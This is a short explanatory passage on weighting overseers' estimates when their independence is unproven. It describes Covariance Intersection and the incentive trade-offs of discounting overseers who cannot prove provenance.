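A system must also decide how to count overseers that don't prove their provenance. When the dependence between estimates is unknown, Bara recommends conservative methods such as Covariance Intersection, which combines estimates safely whatever their correlation. If two estimates of the same quantity each have error variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/2 when their errors are independent. Covariance Intersection leaves the variance at *v* because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

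Under such a rule, a party gains nothing by staying silent about a link, and gains influence only by showing that its evidence is separate. But the rule discounts honest overseers who can't provide proof, such as volunteers without the right hardware or a journalist who won't risk exposing a source. It also makes a false proof more valuable, because overseers without proof no longer dilute the votes of those who have it.
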